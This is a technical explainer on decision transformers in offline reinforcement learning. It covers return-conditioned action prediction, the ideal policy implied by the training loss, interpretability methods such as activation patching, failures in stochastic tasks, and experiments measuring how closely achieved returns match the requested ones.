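# Return and Value Inside Decision Transformers

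## What a decision transformer is and what could be inside it

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses actions by predicting them. It learns from records of behaviour, such as games that other programs have played. At each step, the network receives a number, the reward that was still to come, and learns to predict the action that followed. After training, a user supplies the number, usually a high one, and the network's predicted action becomes the next move. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) introduced the design as an alternative to the usual methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to gain reward.

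The transformer is the architecture behind large language models, and Chen and colleagues used it almost unchanged, with records of play in place of text. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate how much reward each action will bring and then act on the estimates. A decision transformer's training objective does not require such estimates, yet the model often achieves a high score when a user requests one. Several quite different internal mechanisms for turning the requested score into an action would fit this behaviour.

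### Reward, return and value in a small grid

In this example, an agent on a grid of six squares begins at Start and moves right or down until it reaches Goal. The number after each square's name is the reward for entering it.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Start | A: 0 | B: 3 |
| Bottom row | C: 2 | D: 0 | Goal: 1 |

The state is the square the agent occupies, and the actions are its moves. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for picking an action in each state. A trajectory is the full record of one episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The return-to-go at a given step is the sum of the rewards still to come, including the reward for the move the agent is about to make. The grid allows only three trajectories.

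| Route | Rewards | Return | Return-to-go at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, A, B, Goal | 0, 3, 1 | 4 | 4, 4, 1 |
| Start, C, D, Goal | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Start, A, D, Goal | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Suppose the records come from an agent that flips a fair coin at Start and at A, the only squares where it has a choice. The agent's policy is called the behaviour policy because it produced the data. The state value of a square is the expected return from that square under a given policy. An action value is the expected return from taking a particular action there and following the policy afterwards. Under the coin-flipping policy, A has a state value of 2.5, the average of the returns of 4 and 1 that can follow it. Moving right from Start therefore has an action value of 2.5 and moving down has an action value of 3, so Start has a state value of 2.75, the average of the two.

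These figures hold for only one policy. For an agent that always turns right at A, moving right from Start has a value of 4 and is better than moving down. Conventional methods use this dependence by estimating action values, shifting the policy towards the better actions, and estimating again. Value is also easy to confuse with reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among the pitfalls in a chapter on classical value learning. In the grid, the first step down gives an immediate reward of 2 and the first step right gives none, although the best route begins with the step right.

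An action value is the average of a return distribution, which gives the probability of each return that can follow the action. Moving right has a value of 2.5 because it leads to a return of 4 half the time and a return of 1 the other half. A network that takes a return as input has to distinguish an action's value from its return distribution. If a user asks for a return of 4 at Start, the network should move right, because only trajectories that went right earned 4, even though moving down has the higher value under the policy that produced the data.

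### From recorded trajectories to predicted actions

Chen and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of trajectories and cannot try out new actions. Many offline methods learn values by bootstrapping, or updating the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, so errors can build up from state to state. A decision transformer avoids bootstrapping because the return-to-go at each step is just the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the recorded trajectory.

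Each step of a trajectory becomes three tokens, the units that a transformer processes: return-to-go (R), state (s) and action (a), in that order. The sequence is therefore R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂ and so on. For example, the best route through the grid becomes 4, Start, right; 4, A, right; 1, B, down. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of rewards because they wanted actions to depend on future reward.

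The network first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Each of the three kinds of token has its own linear layer, followed by a normalisation step, except that image states use a convolutional network instead of a linear layer. Because the return-to-go is a single number, its linear layer multiplies a learned vector by that number and adds a constant vector, so all return-to-go embeddings lie on one straight line before normalisation. The network also learns a vector for each timestep and adds it to all three tokens of that step, whereas a language model would normally give each token its own position.

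The tokens then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In these, attention lets each position draw information from other positions, and a causal mask limits it to its own position and earlier ones. The state token can thus draw on the current return-to-go, on itself and on the preceding steps, but not on the action that comes next. From the final vector at the state token a linear layer predicts the action. (The pseudocode in the paper takes the output from positions labelled "actions". Read literally, this would let the network see the answer, so the description in the text, with the state token, is the one to follow.)

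For a choice among separate actions the training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action, averaged over the steps in the window:

loss = −(1/K) Σₜ log p(aₜ | returns-to-go and states up to step t, actions before step t)

Here K is the number of steps in the window, so the input holds 3K tokens. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, mean squared error replaces the logarithm. Chen and colleagues also tried having the network predict states and returns-to-go, but this didn't improve performance, so they left both out of the standard model. Its loss therefore has no term for estimating value or predicting the next state. If the network learns to do either, it is because this helps it predict actions.

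Without the return-to-go tokens, the same procedure is behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded moves, both good and bad. Chen and colleagues compared the two on four Atari games with the same architecture, scaling scores so that a professional player gets 100. Including the return can matter a great deal, but not on every task. In Breakout, the average score over three training runs was 267.5 with the return and 138.9 without it, though the runs varied widely. In Qbert, the averages were about level, at 15.4 with the return and 17.3 without it.

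Chen and colleagues used small networks. Those for simulated locomotion had three layers with one attention head each and a window of 20 steps, and those for Atari had six layers with eight heads each and a window of 30 or 50 steps. Cutting the Atari window to a single step lowered the Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that the scores fell because earlier steps help the network identify which of the many policies in the data produced those steps. If so, the return is only one of the inputs a decision transformer uses to determine what kind of policy to imitate.

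### Requesting a return

At test time there is no recorded episode to take the return-to-go from, so the user sets a target return for the whole episode. The network predicts an action, the environment carries it out and gives a reward, and Chen and colleagues subtract that reward from the target before the next prediction. In the grid, a user might set a target of 4. The first move is right and gives no reward, so the target stays at 4. The second move is also right and gives a reward of 3, so the target falls to 1, which equals the reward for the last move, down to Goal.

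Choosing the target return takes judgement. In their Atari experiments, Chen and colleagues set it to roughly the highest return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the highest for Qbert and Seaquest. For most of the locomotion tasks, they used expert-level scores. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) says that targets are generally set above the theoretical maximum, and that targets that are too high or too low make performance worse. In a shortest-path demonstration, Chen and colleagues used the network to generate the target. They trained it to predict returns-to-go as well as actions, then multiplied its predicted probability for each return by a preference for short paths, raised to the tenth power. This produced a target that was both good and, according to the network's predictions, attainable.

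One trained network thus represents many policies. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) formally describes the ideal as a family of policies indexed by the target return. Each policy should behave like the agents in the data that went on to achieve that return.

The window also contains the returns-to-go from earlier steps, which *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues are redundant. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward received between them, and in the standard theory of decisions under partial information, past rewards add nothing to what the observations and actions already reveal about the current state. Under that theory, a good policy needs only the latest return-to-go, though a trained network may still use the earlier ones.

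### Tools for looking inside

A network trained only to predict the behaviour of capable agents might develop some of what makes them capable, such as a part that evaluates options or a part that plans. This is part of why Joseph Bloom (2023) studied decision transformers in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. He described them as simulators of agents, small transformers and reinforcement-learning agents all at once, and hoped that harder tasks would bring out something like search. They are also convenient for experiments because they are conditioned on success through a single number, which an experimenter can vary while holding the rest of the input fixed.

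Much of the vocabulary for this kind of work comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, a transformer carries a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, each layer reads from it and adds its output to it, and a final linear map converts it into scores for the possible outputs. Attention layers move information between positions. They alternate with layers of ordinary neurons, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which work on each position separately.

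An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and add their results to the residual stream independently. Each head has two parts. The query-key or QK circuit decides where the head looks: it compares the vector at the current position i with the vector at every available position j and produces weights A(i, j) that sum to one. The output-value or OV circuit decides what the head writes once it has looked there. If x(j) is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are the head's learned value and output matrices, the head adds

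Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

to the stream at position i. In a decision transformer this has a useful consequence, which Bloom points out. The requested return and the state begin at separate positions, and the network predicts the action from the state's position. Information about the return can get there only through attention heads, so any behaviour that changes with the request must involve at least one of them.

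Elhage and colleagues showed that a language model with one attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a table of simple statistics. The table records which token tends to follow the current one, and which tends to follow it given a particular earlier token. They call the second kind skip-trigrams. An attention head stores skip-trigrams in a compressed form that causes mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". In a decision transformer's equivalent of a skip-trigram, the return is the earlier token, the state is the current token and the action is the output.

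Logits are the unnormalised scores for the actions. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores for two actions, such as right minus down. Heimersheim and Nanda (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024) prefer it to probability because the contributions of different components roughly add up. A component that raises a logit by 2 may change that action's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. A logit difference can also mislead, because it grows by the same amount whether the score for right rises or the score for down falls, so they advise checking the individual scores as well.

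A probe is a small model that an experimenter trains to read a quantity, such as the value of the current state, from the network's internal activations. Probes take little compute to train and are easy to over-interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what one may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. In the grid, for example, the value of a square under a fixed policy depends only on the square, so a flexible enough probe could recover value from any network that represents the agent's location, even if the network never computes value.

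To find out whether a network uses something, an experimenter has to interfere with it. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the behaviour breaks, the component mattered to it in some way. Activation patching is more selective, because it copies an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example from language models. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in another. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the change.

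Decision transformers suit this method because two runs can differ only in the requested return. Suppose that, from Start in the grid, one run has a requested return of 4 and goes right, while another has a requested return of 3 and goes down. Copying the return token's embedding from the first run into the second is uninformative, because it amounts to changing the request. But if copying a single head's output at the state token switches the move from down to right, that output is enough to carry the effect of the request.

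The reverse experiment copies the head's output from the second run into the first. It tests whether the output is necessary for the move right, and Heimersheim and Nanda emphasize that the two directions can disagree. Disabling one of two heads changes nothing if either is enough on its own, and restoring one changes nothing if both are needed. Some networks also have backup components that compensate when another is disabled, and in one study they made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. An ablation with a small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. Patching results also hold only for the kinds of input tested, so a head that carries the difference between requests for 3 and 4 at Start may do something else at A.

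### Four candidate mechanisms

The first candidate is a value mechanism, an internal estimate of how good states or actions are, which the network uses to choose its actions. Evidence for it would be an activation that tracks value where simpler features of the state do not, and that shifts the choice of action in the expected direction when an experimenter alters it. The effect on action matters most, because a probe can easily find a value that the network ignores.

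A search mechanism represents possible future moves and compares them before the network chooses the current one. Evidence for search would be internal representations of at least two alternative continuations, and a change in the current move when an experimenter interferes with those representations. A representation of one future square would not be enough, since a network can predict where a familiar route leads without comparing it with another.

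The network might instead perform trajectory lookup, choosing an action by similarity to training trajectories that had the requested return. A transformer doesn't store a copy of its training data, so its weights would have to encode the trajectories in some form. Strong evidence for lookup would be actions that follow the nearest matching trajectories and that change when experimenters remove those trajectories and retrain the network, even though the remaining data still support the original actions.

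The simplest candidate is a return-dependent rule, which maps a requested return and a feature of the state directly to an action preference. An example is "When the requested return is high and an obstacle is ahead, do not go forward." Evidence for such a rule would be a traceable path from the return token and the state feature to the logit difference, and this path would have to account for the behaviour without an estimate of value or a representation of future steps in between.

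These mechanisms can coexist in one network, which might avoid obstacles by rule and choose between routes by search. A search could also use value estimates to judge the positions it reaches. The distinctions between the mechanisms are also not sharp, since a large enough collection of rules, with one for every combination of state and return in the data, would be hard to tell from a lookup.

Behaviour alone does not always distinguish the four mechanisms either. All four can move right when the request at Start is 4. A network could hold values of 4 for right and 3 for down, assuming good play afterwards, and take the larger. It could also compare the routes, match the one recorded trajectory that earned 4, or apply a rule that links 4 at Start to right. A request for 1 is more revealing. Lookup, a fitted rule and a search for a route with that exact return would all give right, because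 the only trajectory that earned 1 also begins with a move right. A network that picked the move whose value was closest to the request would go down, because 3 is nearer to 1 than 4 is. But a network that held whole return distributions would go right, and no target return in this grid would distinguish it from lookup, a fitted rule or a search.

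## What the training objective requires the model to compute

The lowest loss a decision transformer can reach depends on its training data, so before looking inside a network, one can work out what it would output if it were perfectly trained. Any proposed mechanism has to reproduce that output.

### The ideal policy

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of each action equals that action's share of the recorded steps with the same state and the same return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, used Bayes' rule to split this share into parts. If s is the state, a an action and g the requested return, then

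P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. P(g | s, a) is the probability that a return of g follows that action, which is one entry in the action's return distribution. P(g | s) is the probability of g from that state, averaged over the actions the behaviour policy might take. It is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy therefore multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by how often the requested return followed that action.

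The formula applies to all the methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues call return-conditioned supervised learning. These methods train a policy to predict recorded actions from the state and the return that followed. For a decision transformer, s must include the history in the window as well as the current state. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* reports that including the earlier returns-to-go in that history makes performance worse.

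The return distribution in the formula describes what happened when the behaviour policy continued after the action, which can differ greatly from what the best policy would have achieved. Suppose half the recorded episodes come from a skilled player and half from a beginner, and both start by choosing between two doors into the same room. The skilled player takes the left door 90 per cent of the time and wins 80 per cent of episodes. The beginner takes the right door 90 per cent of the time and wins 20 per cent of episodes. Episodes that begin with the left door therefore end in a win 74 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the right door. Conditioned on a win, the ideal policy takes the left door with probability 0.74, although the best policy would do equally well through either door.

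### A worked example

Consider a state with two actions, L and R, and two possible returns, 0 and 1.

| Action | Probability under β | Return 1 follows | Return 0 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In 1,000 recorded visits to this state, we would expect L to lead to a return of 1 in 80 visits and R to do so in 100. If the requested return is 1, only these 180 visits are relevant, so the probability of R is 100/180, or 0.556. If the requested return is 0, the other 820 visits are relevant. L was taken in 720 of them and R in 100, so the probability of R is 100/820, or 0.122.

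The logit difference between R and L is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is log(100/80), or 0.22, on a request for 1 and log(100/720), or −1.97, on a request for 0. Changing the request therefore moves it by log 9, about 2.20. Bayes' rule divides the logit difference into two terms:

log [P(R | s, g) / P(L | s, g)] = log [β(R | s) / β(L | s)] + log [P(g | s, R) / P(g | s, L)]

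The first term is the log-odds of the action under the behaviour policy. It is −1.39 here and does not depend on the requested return. The second term measures how strongly the requested return favours the action. It is log 5 ≈ 1.61 for a request of 1 and log(5/9) ≈ −0.59 for a request of 0. A network that did not use the request would give log-odds of −1.39 in both cases.

R is five times as likely as L to produce a return of 1, but the ideal policy chooses R only slightly more than half the time because the behaviour policy rarely chose it. The ideal policy doesn't maximise the chance of getting the requested return, or anything else.

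### What the loss leaves undetermined

P(g | s) cancels out of the logit difference. In the example, P(1 | s) is 0.18, which is also the state value because the only returns are 0 and 1. A network can produce the right probabilities for both actions without computing this number. For each requested return, the loss determines only the ratio between the actions' return probabilities, given the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

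Someone who knew P(1 | s) and β could combine them with the policy to recover the action values. The value of R is 0.556 × 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.5, and the value of L is 0.444 × 0.18 / 0.8 = 0.1. With more possible returns, one would do this for each return and take the average.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proved general results of this kind two years before the decision transformer appeared. They also used cross-entropy to train a model that predicts an action from a state and the return that followed. They showed that the value of a state equals the average of

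g · β(a | s) / P(a | s, g)

over the returns that follow any one action a, provided that P(a | s, g) is above zero for every return that can occur. For R, half of the returns are 1 and half are 0, so the average is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.556 = 0.18, as it should be. They used this relation to train agents without a learned value function. But the calculation needs a sample of actual returns as well as the policy and β. The return-conditioned policy does not supply the value by itself.

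In the two-return example, β and the policy's outputs for both requested returns are enough to recover everything, because only a weight of 0.18 on the first output makes their weighted average equal β. Recovery is usually impossible when there are more possible returns than actions. The next table shows two tasks with the same two actions and three possible returns.

| Task and action | Return 0 | Return 1 | Return 2 | Action value |
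|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, L | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Task A, R | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Task B, L | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Task B, R | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.30 |

In both tasks, R is half as likely as L to give a return of 0, three times as likely to give 1, and half as likely to give 2. If the behaviour policy is also the same, the ideal network gives identical outputs in the two tasks for every requested return. Yet R has the higher average return in task A, and L has the higher average return in task B. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible loss in this state without encoding any information that determines which action has the higher value.

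*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) set out the reasoning that led to return conditioning, starting from the observation that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return. A learner can therefore use every trajectory as long as it knows the return. The method is to raise the expected return while keeping the distribution of trajectories and returns close to that of the data. In the solution, trajectories with a given return are distributed as they are in the data, while the requested returns shift upwards. All the improvement comes from choosing which returns to request, and the action predictor only has to imitate the data.

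They also tried conditioning on an action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the state's value. This worked better but required a separately trained value function to calculate the input. Some later models learn to predict returns as well as actions, which directly encourages them to represent value. The standard decision transformer's loss does not directly encourage this, and Bista describes the model as closer to conditional behaviour cloning, though it may still learn to estimate value if this helps it predict actions.

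### Several mechanisms, one output

In the example with L and R, at least four kinds of network would give the correct probabilities.

A network with a value mechanism could hold the action values, 0.1 and 0.5, which are also the probabilities of a return of 1. Multiplying each by the action's probability under β gives 0.08 and 0.10, and rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives R a probability of 0.556. For a request of 0, the network would instead use 0.9 and 0.5, the probabilities of a return of 0.

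A network could also store the finished answers, 0.556 and 0.122, in a table with one entry for each combination of state and request. A third could take a nearest-neighbour average of the actions in the recorded steps most similar to the current state and request. With enough data, it would find R in 100 out of 180 cases.

The return-dependent rule is even simpler. Setting the logit difference to −1.97 + 2.20 × g gives the right answer for both requests, and this needs little more than a direct connection from the return token to the action scores. The coefficient 2.20 reflects the difference between the two return distributions, but the network need not represent either of them, because training can adjust one weight until the predictions fit.

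The four networks have the same loss, and no test that uses this state and these two requests can distinguish them. They may differ on a request for 2, which never occurs in the data. The linear rule gives R a probability of 0.92, whereas a nearest-neighbour average might use the closest recorded return and stay at 0.556. Bayes' rule gives no answer, because both P(2 | s, a) and P(2 | s) are zero. Unfamiliar inputs can provide only weak evidence about which mechanism a network uses, because each mechanism could extrapolate in several ways. For example, a rule might level off beyond the recorded range, and a nearest-neighbour average might weight its neighbours differently.

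### When a high request brings a high return

The ideal policy imitates the steps that preceded a given return, but it may not achieve that return again. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee that it will under three conditions. The dynamics must be nearly deterministic, so that each action in each state leads to a fixed reward and next state except with probability at most ε. The data must cover the requested return, meaning that the behaviour policy achieves it with probability at least α from every starting state. Finally, the conditioning function, which sets the requested return at each step, must be consistent, lowering the request by exactly the reward received, as in the standard procedure.

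If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected return then falls short of the average request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible return of 10. If only one trajectory in a thousand reaches the requested return (α = 0.001), the bound rises to about 100 and guarantees nothing. In a deterministic task ε is zero, so requesting the best achievable return produces optimal behaviour as long as the data contain that return.

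An example shows why the bound depends on both ε and α. One action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 0, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 1 per cent of the time. The other action returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, and the behaviour policy chooses it 99 per cent of the time. A return of 1 is 99 times as likely after the good action, but the behaviour policy chooses the bad action 99 times as often. These ratios cancel, so when the requested return is 1, the ideal policy picks each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.99. Requesting 0, the only other possible return, gives a lower average.

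*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this example with 1,000 recorded choices, varying how often the data contained the better action. Return-conditioned learning favored neither action at any of these frequencies, as the formula predicts.

Later theory relaxes these conditions but does not remove them. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) allows rewards to vary slightly around their expected values, which extends the analysis to continuous rewards. Under further assumptions about the data and the model, it shows that the gap between the requested and the achieved return is a small bias plus a random term that shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*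 (2025) studies related methods that alternate between training and collecting new data, and proves that their policies and values change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random.

Coverage can fail even when the behaviour policy is the only source of randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the first move leads to one of two branches. Rewarded steps give 1 in the better branch and 0.5 in the worse one, but the behaviour policy takes them much less often in the better branch. The probability of collecting a total return of k therefore falls as 0.1ᵏ in the better branch and 0.25ᵏ in the worse one. Requesting a return of 3 multiplies the odds of the worse first move by 2.5³, or about 16. In an episode of H steps, only requests above H/2 favour the better move, and the behaviour policy reaches such returns with probability at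 most 10 to the power −H/2, which is one trajectory in ten billion when H is 20. A method that learns values by bootstrapping can work them out from the individual transitions, without seeing a complete trajectory with a high return.

They tested the same weakness in trained networks using a point that moves around a plane with a goal region at its centre. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. They compared a decision transformer and a simpler return-conditioned network with two methods that learn values and two forms of behaviour cloning, under three reward schemes. In the hardest scheme, the reward was 1 per step in the goal and −1 per step in a ring around it, so a random walk that reached the goal would usually lose more in the ring than it gained in the goal. Neither return-conditioned method learned to achieve a positive return. Both also had difficulty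 when only the goal gave a reward. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, but not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), the more stable of the two value-learning methods.

These results are evidence against the idea that a decision transformer reliably works out the best route from the individual transitions in its data. They are weaker evidence about what the architecture could learn, because almost no recorded trajectory in the hardest scheme had a positive return. A network could fail completely when asked for a positive return and still have a low training loss.

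Results on standard benchmarks from 2022 were more mixed. The value-learning methods did far better in mazes where a good route requires combining parts of different trajectories. On a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, the decision transformer did better than IQL, and the other value-learning method was unstable. With 5,000 expert trajectories on the same task, the value-learning methods recovered. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used three training runs per method and reported the best of a few settings, so small differences mean little.

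They also compared return conditioning with a cruder procedure that imitates only the highest-return trajectories. The two have similar theoretical guarantees. The main advantage of return conditioning is that it can also learn about the environment from poor trajectories, but it has to fit a different policy for each return.

### Luck

Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Only the gamble ever returns 5, so P(5 | safe) is zero and the ideal policy always gambles when asked for a return of 5. It then gets 0.5 on average, which is the gamble's action value. If asked for a return of 1, it would choose the safe action and get 1.

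*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) traces the problem to selecting trajectories by outcome. Among the trajectories that returned 5, every gamble succeeded, because the failed gambles have a different return. The network in effect imitates agents in a world where gambles always succeed.

Conditioning on a lower target return does not always help. In their example, the behaviour policy chooses evenly among three actions. The first always returns 1, the second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also has a negative average and never returns exactly 1. Of the trajectories with a return of 1, two-thirds come from the first action and one-third from the second. Imitating them gives an average return of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17. More data only makes the network's estimate of these proportions more accurate.

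Suppose a decision transformer internally calculated the expected return of each action and always chose the action with the highest. On a request for 5, it would choose the safe action and give zero probability to the gamble, which is the action taken in every trajectory that returned 5. Its cross-entropy loss would then be infinite. Choosing the action whose expected return is closest to the request would fail in the same way, because the safe action's expected return of 1 is closer to 5 than the gamble's 0.5. A network near the minimum of its loss on such data therefore can't be choosing by expected value alone. It might still calculate expected values, but its choices have to depend on the probabilities of particular returns.

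This argument is much weaker in a deterministic task, where matching a request for the highest available return and maximising value lead to the same actions. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual tests, including Atari games and simulated locomotion, are deterministic or close to it. A model could therefore score highly on them with or without an inner maximiser that responds to high requests.

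Paster and colleagues built three tasks in which luck matters. The first was the three-action gamble. The second was Connect Four against an opponent that has a 20 per cent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the games in the data came from a near-optimal player and half from a player who only used that column, so a win could reflect either skill or an opponent's lapse. The third was a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The table shows the best average return of a decision transformer, of a value-learning method called conservative Q-learning, and of ESPER, their proposed fix. The highest possible score is 1 in every task.

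| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gamble | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the gamble, the decision transformer's score varied by about 0.24 between training runs, so the score is consistent with the −0.17 that the formula gives for a requested return of 1. In 2048, the decision transformer performed no better when trained on all 5 million steps than on 5 per cent of them. The Connect Four result is less certain, because the paper gives the return-conditioned agent's average as no more than 0.2 in its text but 0.8 in its table.

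ESPER first groups trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help predict what the environment will do next. It then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average return and trains the policy as before. In the choice between the safe action and the gamble, grouping by action would label every gamble 0.5 and every safe choice 1, so a request for 1 would produce the safe action. The method depends on a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping can vary between training runs. In deterministic tasks, ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning.

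In theory, this kind of training can reliably achieve a goal only if, given the history so far, knowing that the goal was reached reveals nothing more about the environment's random transitions. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to the original proof, which Paster and colleagues corrected by requiring the policy to remember the whole history.

Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER does not handle randomness in rewards, and that it can blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. Their method replaces the return with a learned summary of the future, and penalises any information in that summary about chance rewards or transitions. At test time it draws many summaries, estimates the return of each with a separate value function, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. On FrozenLake, a slippery grid where moves often go sideways, it still learned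 reasonable policies from data with many random actions, while the decision transformer did little better than behaviour cloning. In both ESPER and this method, a separately trained component estimates the expected return, and the action predictor still only imitates the actions that accompany its input in the training data.

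## How far actions follow the requested return

How much the ideal policy's action probabilities change with the requested return depends on the data. A trained network may respond more or less strongly than the ideal policy. The simplest check is to run the network with many different requested returns and record the return it achieves for each.

### Sweeping the target return

In 2021, Chen and colleagues compared the target return given to Decision Transformers with the return the models achieved, using four Atari games and several simulated robots. The robot models had learned from medium-replay data, which contain everything one agent did while it trained to a middling level of skill. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. They matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker.

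A correlation between requested and earned returns is weaker evidence than a match. A network that earned 40, 50 and 60 when asked for 0, 50 and 100 would have a correlation of exactly 1 and still miss by 40 at both ends. Earned returns also don't always match the request. For their main HalfCheetah results, Chen and colleagues requested a return of 6,000, about half of what an expert earns, and the model trained on medium-replay data earned about 4,300.

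*Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* reports requesting a higher return in Seaquest than the best recorded episode had earned, and takes the result as a sign that the network sometimes extrapolates. The ideal policy is undefined for such returns, so the result depends on how the network extends a trend beyond the range of the data. Beating the best recorded episode need not involve new behaviour. The training set was 1 per cent of a much longer record, and a network could exceed the best episode in that set just by playing well more consistently.

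Subtracting each reward from the requested return does not seem to matter much for achieving high scores. Chen and colleagues also trained models for Hopper, a one-legged robot, on data in which all the reward arrived at the final step, so the return-to-go stayed constant for the whole episode. Delaying the reward lowered the score from 82.7 to 78.5 with medium-replay data and from 107.6 to 107.3 with data that included an expert. This experiment did not test whether the model could hit intermediate targets.

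### Missed targets and a redesign

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) measured how far the standard model's returns were from those requested. For each dataset, they took the range between the bottom and top 5 per cent of recorded returns, spaced seven targets evenly across it, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 100. They trained three models per task and ran each for 100 episodes per target, or ten in Atari. The error is the average absolute gap between the target and the achieved return. A policy that always earned 50 on this scale would have an error of 28.6.

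The table averages their results over four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Medium data come from one moderately skilled agent, and medium-expert data add an equal amount from an expert.

| Training data | Error of the standard model | Error of the redesigned model |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

With medium-replay data, the standard model's errors on HalfCheetah and Walker were only 7.2 and 8.1, which fits the close match that Chen and colleagues saw. The model clearly failed on the ant, a four-legged robot, with an error of 23.2. For every target, the ant's return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, because the ant kept collecting reward at the same pace after it had earned everything the user requested.

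The large errors with medium data may have a different cause. When one agent produces all the data, differences in return may come more from chance than from its choice of actions, and then even the ideal policy would act almost the same whatever return was requested. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the difficulty on two of these datasets, Ant and HalfCheetah, to a very uneven distribution of returns. Their redesign reduced the error on HalfCheetah only from 36.9 to 36.3.

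To explain the ant's behaviour, Tanaka and colleagues examined the first attention layer of the standard model. They averaged the attention weights from the current state token over whole episodes and found that most of the weight went to state tokens and little to returns-to-go. The weights sum to one, so more weight on states leaves less for returns. The researchers concluded that almost no information about the requested return reaches the action.

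Their redesign separates the returns-to-go from the states and actions. Ordinary self-attention runs over the states and actions alone, and two new components then bring in the returns. The first, which they call the Sequence Return Aligner, is an attention layer in which state and action tokens can attend only to return tokens. If x is the vector at a state or action token and z is the weighted sum of return vectors that it collects, the layer computes

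x + (1 + λ) ⊗ z

where ⊗ multiplies entry by entry and the network calculates λ from x and z. The second component, the Stepwise Return Aligner, uses only the return-to-go R from the same timestep. It normalises x and then computes

(1 + γ(R)) ⊗ x + β(R)

where small networks calculate γ and β from the return. Both components start training with λ, γ and β at zero. The training loss is the same as before.

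According to the paper's results section, the redesign reduced the error by 44.6 per cent on MuJoCo and 65.5 per cent on Atari. The introduction gives reductions of 54.9 and 34.4 per cent, but these look like the shares of the error that remained, since the tabulated errors imply reductions of about 45 and 69 per cent. Much of the Atari improvement comes from Qbert, where the standard model's error was 184 with a standard error of 137. Without Qbert, the Atari reduction is about 49 per cent.

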